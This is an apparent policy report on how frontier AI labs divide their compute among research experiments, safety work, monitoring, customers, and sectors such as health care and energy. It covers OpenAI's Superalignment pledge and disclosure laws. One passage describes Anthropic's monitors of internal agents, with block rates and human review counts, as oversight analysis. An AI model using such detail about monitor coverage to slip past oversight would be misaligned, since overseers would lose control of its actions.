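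The two results come from the same data, so the disagreement is about which experiments matter. Labs have plenty of room to automate research if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but much less if many findings fail to carry over to large models, as happened with the project on supervision. Data from four labs over eleven years cannot settle this, particularly since there were AI systems doing research in only a few of those years.

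Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, favours a value of r near zero for increases of less than about thirtyfold. In its preferred formula, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made staff four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research assumes that better algorithms drive two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would require staff to be about 5.3 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for labour. With those values, the same fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

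Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If the overall pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments have equal weight and r is near zero, the researchers' effective speed must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the necessary gain today at around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but the match is limited evidence because of METR's criticism of staff surveys.

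If r in the formula were −1 and the weights equal, no gain in labour could more than double the rate of algorithmic progress. By Redwood Research's figures, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. So if METR's estimate of the pace is right, either labour and compute are not such strict complements, or Anthropic increased the effective compute for its experiments, whether by choosing better experiments or by using more chips.

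Some evidence suggests that AI can choose better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

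Better choices have the same effect in the formula as extra chips. With labour multiplied by ten and effective compute by 2.3, output rises 3.7-fold at r = −1, compared with 1.8-fold from labour alone. At r near zero it rises 4.8-fold. A lab would get the full gain only if its own researchers chose experiments no better than the recruited experts did and the model's judgement held up on experiments much larger than those in the test. Still, this considerably weakens the compute-bottleneck argument, which treats the value of a chip-hour as fixed, because automation seems able to raise that value.

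*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably used more chips as well. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the lab has good reason to increase its compute for experiments in proportion. If Anthropic did so, Redwood Research's formula attributes 55 per cent of the resulting gain to labour and 45 per cent to compute. Dividing the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI in the same way attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute for experiments.

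Anthropic's spending on everything other than paying customers rose sharply in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with a large expansion. But that spending includes free users and training runs, and some of the rise may reflect higher prices. The lab was also already adding chips before October 2025, so continued growth at the old rate would not explain an acceleration. Settling the question would require quarterly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute since 2024.

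Tadepalli and METR may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic moved chips into experiments because AI had made more ideas worth testing, the extra compute was itself a result of automation. AI then gets most of the credit when Anthropic's pace is compared with what it would have been without AI. The relevant comparison for regulators is with Anthropic's pace if it had AI but no additional chips, which shows how much compute still matters. Tadepalli concludes that this comparison favours rules restricting compute for research.

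According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expected compute for experiments to be plentiful or expected Anthropic to buy more.

### AI 2027's forecast of the split

Before any of these measurements existed, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected how a leading lab would divide its compute between agents and experiments. It was part of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development within three years. Dean called the projected split "a best guess not an informed forecast".

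| Use of a leading lab's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean expected the share of the lab's compute used to run AI researchers to level off at 6 per cent, because research labour would become abundant and experiments scarce. By the end of 2027 the lab would have the equivalent of 15 million H100s and run 600,000 copies of its AI researcher. Each copy would need about one and a half H100s to run and have nearly nine for its experiments. On this view, a lab that reported only the compute its agents used for inference would leave out most of the compute used to automate research.

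Dean's forecast was close on the leading lab's computing power. It projected an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI rise from 386,000 at the start of that year to 1.74 million at the end. The forecast was less accurate on spending, projecting $30 billion in 2026, whereas OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

The results for customers are mixed. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on inference, well above Dean's 30 per cent. Anthropic's limit of 27 per cent for paying customers in the first half of 2026 is close to the 28 per cent in the forecast, although including free users could raise its figure.

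Dean seems to have underestimated how much compute goes to experiments, or at least to have counted many of them as something else. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, or roughly 7 per cent of all its compute. Dean forecast 40 per cent for training runs and 4 per cent for experiments. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Dean's training runs could include large models that OpenAI never released. But the forecast still allots little compute to the other research, which took most of the money.

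This may help explain why acceleration arrived early. Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. AI 2027 forecasts that the lab will raise the share of its compute used for experiments from 6 per cent in 2026 to 14 per cent in the first quarter of 2027 and 35 per cent in the last. If labs were already using a large share of their chips for experiments, they could start benefiting from automated researchers without waiting for that shift.

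## How much goes to safety work?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which measured its own compute for one week in July 2026 and found that safety research took about 6 per cent of its research compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one kind of safety research. The promise could be read in several ways, but people familiar with the work of the team doing that research say it received far less.

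### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic released the figure on 17 September 2026. Until then, people outside frontier labs had no way to find out how much went into safety research, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026). Anthropic tracks compute because it shows where developers concentrate their efforts, and called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

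The 6 per cent is a share of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, so it excludes chips serving customers. Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 per cent for research led by AI. Implicator, IT之家 and Park read this as the share of AI-led research that went to safety. EconoTimes reads it differently, but the other three are probably right. If they are, Anthropic has not said how much compute AI-led research used, but it can't have been much more than half of the research compute, or its safety projects alone would have exceeded 6 per cent of the total.

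An automated classifier seems to have sorted the jobs, since Park writes that an outside check would require rerunning the classifier on a random sample and publishing the category definitions. The hardest jobs to sort are those that make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic did not count these as safety research. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it more useful and less likely to do damage, so it would count as capability research under this rule.

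Anthropic calls the 6 per cent conservative partly because it excludes mixed work, and that exclusion could matter more than any error in the counting. If a tenth of the other 94 per cent was mixed work, safety research and mixed work together took about 15 per cent. But including mixed work would also be a problem, because a lab can describe almost any improvement to a model as making it safer.

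The figure also leaves out the compute used by safety classifiers, the models that check customers' conversations for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format for reporting compute that gives these classifiers their own category. Its example is a lab that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research and 4 per cent for safeguard classifiers. The percentages are invented, but the 4 per cent for other research is about 6 per cent of all research compute, in line with Anthropic's figure. If a real lab's classifiers used as much compute as its safety research, a figure that left them out would count only half of the lab's safety compute.

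Six per cent of Anthropic's research compute is a lot of money. The company's compute and infrastructure expense averaged about $750 million a week in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 70 per cent of that, safety research used roughly $32 million of compute a week, or about $1.6 billion a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's entire compute spending in 2023 at $433 million. So a small share of today's budget can pay for much more safety research than the company could have afforded in 2023. But capability research has grown too, and if the aim is for safety methods to keep pace with stronger models, the share may matter more than the dollar amount.

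One week is a short sample. If safety research used 6 units of compute every week while other research varied between 60 and 140 units, depending on whether a large training run was under way, the safety share would vary between 9 and 4 per cent without any change in safety work. The share could also rise in the weeks before a release, when staff test a new model most heavily. A lab could choose to publish figures for a week when its safety share was high, although nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

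Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and says comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. It also expects the numbers to change if labs agree on pacing, deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI advances. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Until they check the compute split, the 6 per cent figure is Anthropic's own count.

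### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The pledge covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. It also did not specify how OpenAI would spread that compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one source, the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

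The choice makes a great difference when a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table gives the share of each year's compute that would go to the pledge:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
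| 20 units, mostly in the last year (1, 1, 1 and 17) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The third reading treats the pledge as a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, which the team would use every year. The fourth reading, the popular one, would give safety 40 times as much compute as the first. Under either 20-unit reading, OpenAI could provide nothing for three years and still meet the pledge with 0.7 per cent of its compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027.

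Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Capacity can grow faster than spending as chips improve, and Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet imply 4.5-fold growth in 2025. At that rate, the pledged share would shrink faster than the table shows.

The team seems to have received little compute, however the promise is read. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with its work, and all said that it never got close to 20 per cent even of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. According to these sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though its total use was far below the promised amount.

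The sources disagreed about when the team began to have trouble getting compute. Five said access worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and a staff revolt brought Altman back. One said the team had struggled from the start. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

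Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and they emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. This would move safety work closer to product development, where it is harder to separate from capability research.

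Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team, and that the company was still upholding it.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. Many readers connected the compute with Leike's team because OpenAI introduced both in the same sentence, but the company also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". The compute was for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, not only for Leike's group. The letter to the senators referred more broadly to "AI safety", which could include filters for ChatGPT or tests of current products. OpenAI had therefore widened the range of work that could count towards the 20 per cent.

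In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. If that is a share of all OpenAI's compute while the team existed, it is well below the 5 per cent that an even spread would have provided in the first year of the example. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal pledge, because other teams' work might count and the company could leave most of the compute until the end. Settling that would require a record of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and of what it has given to every safety project since. The refused requests are stronger evidence of how the company treated the team, because they do not depend on how the 20 per cent is read.

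### Other labs and the count of publications

There is much less evidence on other labs. Outsiders cannot work out a safety share for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI because there are no estimates of their research compute. The estimate for OpenAI in 2025 includes safety work but does not list it separately.

Finke (2026) tried to compare labs by counting what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used Google's Gemini Flash model to estimate, from titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded these probabilities to a yes or no for safety and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety items over time.

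The safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen markedly, while OpenAI's had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally, despite Anthropic's reputation as the more safety-minded company. Google DeepMind safety researchers Finke knew seemed to find it harder than their peers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand, but it concerns resources, which the publication count does not measure.

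The count has serious faults, many of which Finke acknowledged. The companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. A paper in Google DeepMind's index is a different kind of item from a post on the front page of a company's website, and OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. Anthropic's apparent decline could just mean that its product teams had begun to write more. Commenters on the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* added that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety articles appear, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models.

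One commenter pointed out that labs also keep most of their frontier capability research secret. A lab with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish 8 of the safety projects and 5 of the capability projects. Safety would then make up 62 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its projects. If the lab began publishing more of its capability work, safety's share of its publications would fall even though its research had not changed. Finke suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors, which would help with missing articles but not with secrecy.

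Publications also reveal little about compute in particular. Anthropic's agents carried out a project on weak supervision for $18,000, while Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI around $390 million. Each could produce one post, so a count would give them the same weight. Counting publications may help to track what labs want the public to know about their research, but it is a poor substitute for a measurement like Anthropic's.

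### Does safety work need much compute?

Even an accurate safety share would not show whether a lab neglects safety, because some useful safety research needs few chips. Anthropic says its own 6 per cent does not measure its total safety effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. A researcher who designs a test for deception or studies a model's internal workings may need time and access to the right model more than extra chips. Access can be the main obstacle for people outside the labs, who cannot examine an unreleased model however much compute they rent.

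The project on weak supervision partly supports this argument. Anthropic notes that people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and $18,000 is a trivial sum for a frontier lab. If good problems and scoring rules are scarce, doubling the compute for safety research might achieve little until the lab hires more people who can supply them.

But the same project shows why safety researchers ask for more chips. Its result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a lab can only find out whether a method works at that scale by trying it there. At $20 million a run, training a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model once with a new safety method and once without it would cost about $40 million, more than 2,000 times the cost of the agents' project. Many methods change only the later stages of training, so a lab could often start both versions from the same pre-trained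 model and pay far less. Even then, a proper comparison at full scale could use up the yearly budget of a team limited to small experiments.

OpenAI's Superalignment team ran into this limit. It had people, access to OpenAI's models and problems to work on, but it wanted more chips than the company would give it. The team still published a useful study in December 2023 on having a weaker model control a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic's agents later worked on. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Refused requests are better evidence of a shortage than a low percentage, because one lab might use 6 per cent of its computing power for safety research and grant every reasonable request, while another uses 10 per cent and turns half of them down.

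Automation makes compute more important to safety research. As Tadepalli argues of research in general, people without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. The production function from the previous section gives a sense of how the balance shifts. With equal weights and r = −1, doubling a team's compute raises its output by 33 per cent. If AI agents first multiply the team's research labour by ten, doubling the compute raises output by 83 per cent:

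1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 3.33, compared with 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.82

When r is near zero, doubling compute raises output by 41 per cent however much labour the team has. So the argument that people are the bottleneck weakens as agents take over more of the work, provided that compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other. The argument holds up better if agents remain poor at choosing safety problems, because extra copies would then add little useful labour.

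Anthropic's percentages suggest that AI led a larger share of safety research than of other research. If 12 per cent of AI-led research compute and 6 per cent of all research compute went to safety, AI's share of safety compute was about twice its share of other research compute. For example, if AI-led research used a quarter of all research compute, it used half of the compute for safety and 23 per cent of the compute for everything else. One possible reason is that many safety tests have clear scores, which makes them easier to hand to agents. But a few large training runs led by people would also lower AI's share of capability research, and data from a single week cannot distinguish these explanations.

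Monitoring needs compute in proportion to how much AI systems do. In August 2026 a monitor at Anthropic checked every action its internal agents took, according to Park, and about 30,000 agents were active at once on the most heavily used platform alone. IT之家 reports more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 370 a second. One system checked actions before agents carried them out and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system examined completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. People could not read even the flagged material in full, so most of this oversight depends on running more models.

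The compute needed for monitoring depends mainly on the size of the monitor. If the monitor reads everything the agents read and write, one a tenth the size of the agents' model adds about 10 per cent to their operations, and one as large as their model would double them. If the agents' own inference took 10 per cent of a lab's compute, monitors of these sizes would take between 1 and 10 per cent of the total. The chip time could be lower, because chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 allocated 2 per cent of a leading lab's compute to monitoring in 2026 and 4 per cent by the end of 2027, within this range.

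A lab that runs twice as many agents needs about twice as much monitoring to keep the same level of oversight. If it counted monitoring as safety work, its safety share could rise because it was automating capability research faster.

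## How much reaches health care, energy and other sectors?

No frontier lab seems to publish how much of its compute goes to each economic sector. OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish studies of how people use their models, which mostly count conversations or messages and sometimes tokens. According to these studies, people often ask ChatGPT about health, and a coding agent generates most of the text that OpenAI's business customers receive. The studies contain almost nothing about energy.

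### What the usage studies count

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations with Claude and used a classifier to label the purpose and main output of each. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent. Anthropic also matched work tasks to the occupations that usually perform them. Computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 per cent of Claude use but only 4 per cent of American jobs. These figures don't give a total for health care or energy, because a programmer may work for a hospital or a power company.

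More than 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, and 40 million people a day ask about it, according to an OpenAI study reported in Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks eight industries among its business customers on four measures, without giving shares. Health care and social assistance comes sixth or seventh on each measure, and energy is not one of the eight.

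The figures for science show what researchers do with Claude, but not how much of its total use is research. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of the Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

A sector's share of AI use can look very different when measured in tokens instead of messages. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages in a 2025 study summarised by the United Nations University. But in June 2026, OpenAI's agent Codex, which programmers adopted first, generated 64 per cent of the output tokens that business customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. These figures cover different customers and dates, but long agent tasks probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI's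 *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated count of messages, excludes Codex and business accounts.

Outsiders depend on whatever the labs choose to analyse. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that published analyses often address the lab's questions rather than those of outside researchers. Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies and collected the data for them. Researchers could use the same arrangement to count tokens by sector.

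### Why a share of conversations is not a share of compute

A hypothetical lab handles 100 conversations. Five are short questions about health, 94 are short questions about other topics, and in the last, an agent spends the afternoon rewriting a company's software.

| Use | Conversations | Tokens in each | Share of conversations | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 5 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
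| Other questions | 94 | 1,000 | 94% | 4.5% |
| Agent task | 1 | 2,000,000 | 1% | 95.3% |

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model needs more operations per token. If the agent's model had five times as many parameters as the model that answered the questions, health would account for about 0.05 per cent of the operations. The difference in chip time would be smaller if the agent used most of its tokens to read existing text.

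In Anthropic's data, token use varies widely even among ordinary work conversations. Conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median, so one app takes as many tokens as 15 or more explanations. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. These comparisons exclude Claude Code and do not adjust for model size. The full range in compute is probably much wider, because Opus, Anthropic's larger model, serves 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of other conversations.

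### How compute reaches a sector

Most people in health care or energy probably use a lab's general products, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A nurse may use the same chatbot to summarise a medical paper and to plan a holiday, so the lab has to classify each conversation to know which sector it served.

Labs and other companies also build products for particular sectors, such as a health assistant that connects a model to patients' records. If another company builds the assistant, that company pays the lab for each use of the model. The lab might record that use under software, because its customer is a software company, even though doctors use the product.

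Some labs also do applied science themselves. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A lab would normally count training such a system as research compute, although biologists elsewhere benefit from it. They can also look up AlphaFold's published predictions without using DeepMind's chips, so a small amount of compute can be useful to many people. The customers' share of a lab's compute therefore leaves out some of what the lab contributes to medicine.

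### Health questions and a fusion reactor

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of AI use in health care. People use it to understand symptoms, compare treatments and deal with medical bills. Between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week are about health insurance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. OpenAI also looked at parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Over four weeks in late 2025, people there sent an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week.

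Nobody has published what the compute for these answers costs, but a rough limit is possible. If health messages, at 5 per cent of the total, used as much compute as the average for everything OpenAI served, they would have cost a little over $400 million of the company's estimated $8 billion of inference spending in 2025. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure in the title of UNU's summary, that is just under one cent per health message. The true cost is probably lower, because the average includes long tasks for businesses. If health messages used a fifth of the average, they would have cost about $80 million, or about 1 per cent of inference spending.

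The energy example is at a much earlier stage. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a machine meant to demonstrate fusion power. The company will use AI to create a digital twin of SPARC, a computer model that engineers can use to simulate and improve how the machine runs. The project is one of 12 that share $159 million of public money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Another of the 12 will use AI to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

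The average award, about $13 million, could rent about 760 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour. The actual number would be much lower, since the award presumably also pays for staff and equipment. The Department of Energy's description of the SPARC project doesn't mention a frontier lab, so the project may not use any lab's compute. Still, it shows that a serious energy project can be very small by the labs' standards. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would pay for all 12 awards in a little over a day.

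### Public programmes

Both energy projects belong to the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Burt reported in July, in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026), that the federal government had committed more than $5 billion. By October the programme had selected 297 projects, about 6 per cent of the more than 5,000 proposals reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

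Technology companies contribute part of the computing power. Eleven of them have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, which researchers can spend on the issuing company's services. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026: *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). OpenAI's pledge equals 0.4 per cent of its planned compute spending for 2026.

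Credits can also cost a lab less than their stated value. If OpenAI had margins like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 and valued its credits at normal prices, providing $200 million of credits would cost it about $30 million.

The programme is also adding public machines. Lux, its first supercomputer, went into service in November 2026 for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Argonne National Laboratory wants to build a much larger centre with 100,000 AI chips, paid for largely by private investors (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). If each chip matched Nvidia's GB200, the centre would have the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s, or 15 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

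Science can get more AI compute without getting more money. The White House's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office diverts research funds to it. If the programme does displace laboratory work, scientists could have less new data to analyse with the added chips.

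### Chips outside the labs

Health care and energy companies can also use AI without going through a frontier lab. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The five labs' share of running chips depends on how quickly new chips enter service. Epoch AI estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Its separate estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the 16 million or 51 per cent of the 12 million. These percentages exclude the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which could add about 5 percentage points.

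A hospital or power company might use some of the remaining chips to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or a specialised model for biology or robotics. The labs' usage studies would miss all of this. But many of the remaining chips do unrelated work. Outside estimates suggest, for example, that Meta used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

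The labs' share of the world's computing power is also likely to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of operational compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, and Epoch AI considers these two labs the most likely cause. Their growth may therefore make AI more expensive for a hospital that rents its own chips, while making the labs' products easier to get.

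### Would more compute speed diffusion?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that moving compute from risky automated research to inference and new applications could speed diffusion, the spread of existing AI across the economy. This would work only to the extent that a shortage of compute limits the use of AI.

Some users want more than they can get, as Anthropic's unmet demand suggests. A lab with more chips could give free users higher limits or better models. People who ask ChatGPT about their health could benefit quickly, because they don't need a hospital to buy software or change its procedures.

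Most organisations seem to face obstacles other than a shortage of chips. OpenAI compares the tenth of its business customers that use AI most heavily with typical firms near the middle. In June 2026, the leading firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January, although both groups had access to the same models. Twenty-one per cent of active users at the leading firms used plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9 per cent at typical firms. Differences in budget could explain part of the gap, and OpenAI has an interest in persuading companies to use more. But a shortage of chips at OpenAI would not explain why typical firms use so few of the features they already have.

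Anthropic's experience shows that organisations with plenty of AI can still run short of human attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A hospital would probably have more trouble, since mistakes can injure patients and someone has to take responsibility for checking the work.

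Data can be just as scarce. The scientists in Anthropic's study most often use Claude for data analysis, but they ranked gathering data and coming up with ideas as more important to their results. Extra inference would not replace the Genesis programme's efforts to provide more data. One project will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train better models on it, and the programme also plans to give chronic disease researchers access to government health and environmental data.

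The effect of regulation is harder to measure with usage statistics, because they don't record the uses that rules prevent. Typical firms use a similar number of tokens per active user across industries, but this doesn't show that health care's rules matter little. A hospital that barred most of its staff from using AI would still look typical if the few permitted users were active. Regulation also slows the steps that follow the AI's work. A drug still has to pass clinical trials, and a power plant still needs permits and years of construction, even if a model helped design them quickly.

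Extra compute for customers would not necessarily go to health care or energy either. Paying customers had at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If they had that much and gained another 10 percentage points, their compute would grow by 37 per cent. Anthropic would presumably sell much of the increase to the customers already asking for more, many of whom write software. Credits reserved for science, like those in the Genesis Mission, direct compute to a sector more reliably.

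Compute may become a tighter limit as other professions adopt agents. OpenAI (2025) reported that its business in the median sector had grown more than sixfold in a year. Between February and June 2026, weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in companies' legal departments and fivefold among engineers. If doctors also adopted agents, a two-million-token task on one patient's records would use as many tokens as 2,000 short health questions.

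## What must labs disclose about compute today?

No AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires a lab to report how it divides its compute. These laws use compute mainly to decide which companies they cover, and only the EU's requires labs to report an amount, which is the total used to train a single model. Public companies have to disclose more, because their accounts separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. But no rule requires them to separate safety work from capability research.

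In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) listed the data that would help outsiders follow automated research, including each company's compute use by task. They found that US federal and state laws require very little of this data to be public.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Compute information required | Who receives it | Split by use? |
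|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None (compute sets the threshold) | Nobody | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | None (compute sets the threshold) | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Total for training each model | AI Office, on request | No |
| US securities law | In force for companies selling shares to the public | Costs in dollars | Everyone | Customers from research only |
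| US rule proposed in 2024 | Never finalised | Large training runs and clusters | Commerce Department | No |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

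At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o needed at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it below the threshold. GPT-4.5 would probably exceed it, since 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at 25 per cent utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A developer above the threshold doesn't have to disclose how far above it is. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report, but the report doesn't have to include compute figures. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

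Publishing the compute total used for the threshold wouldn't reveal much about how a lab divides its computing power, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

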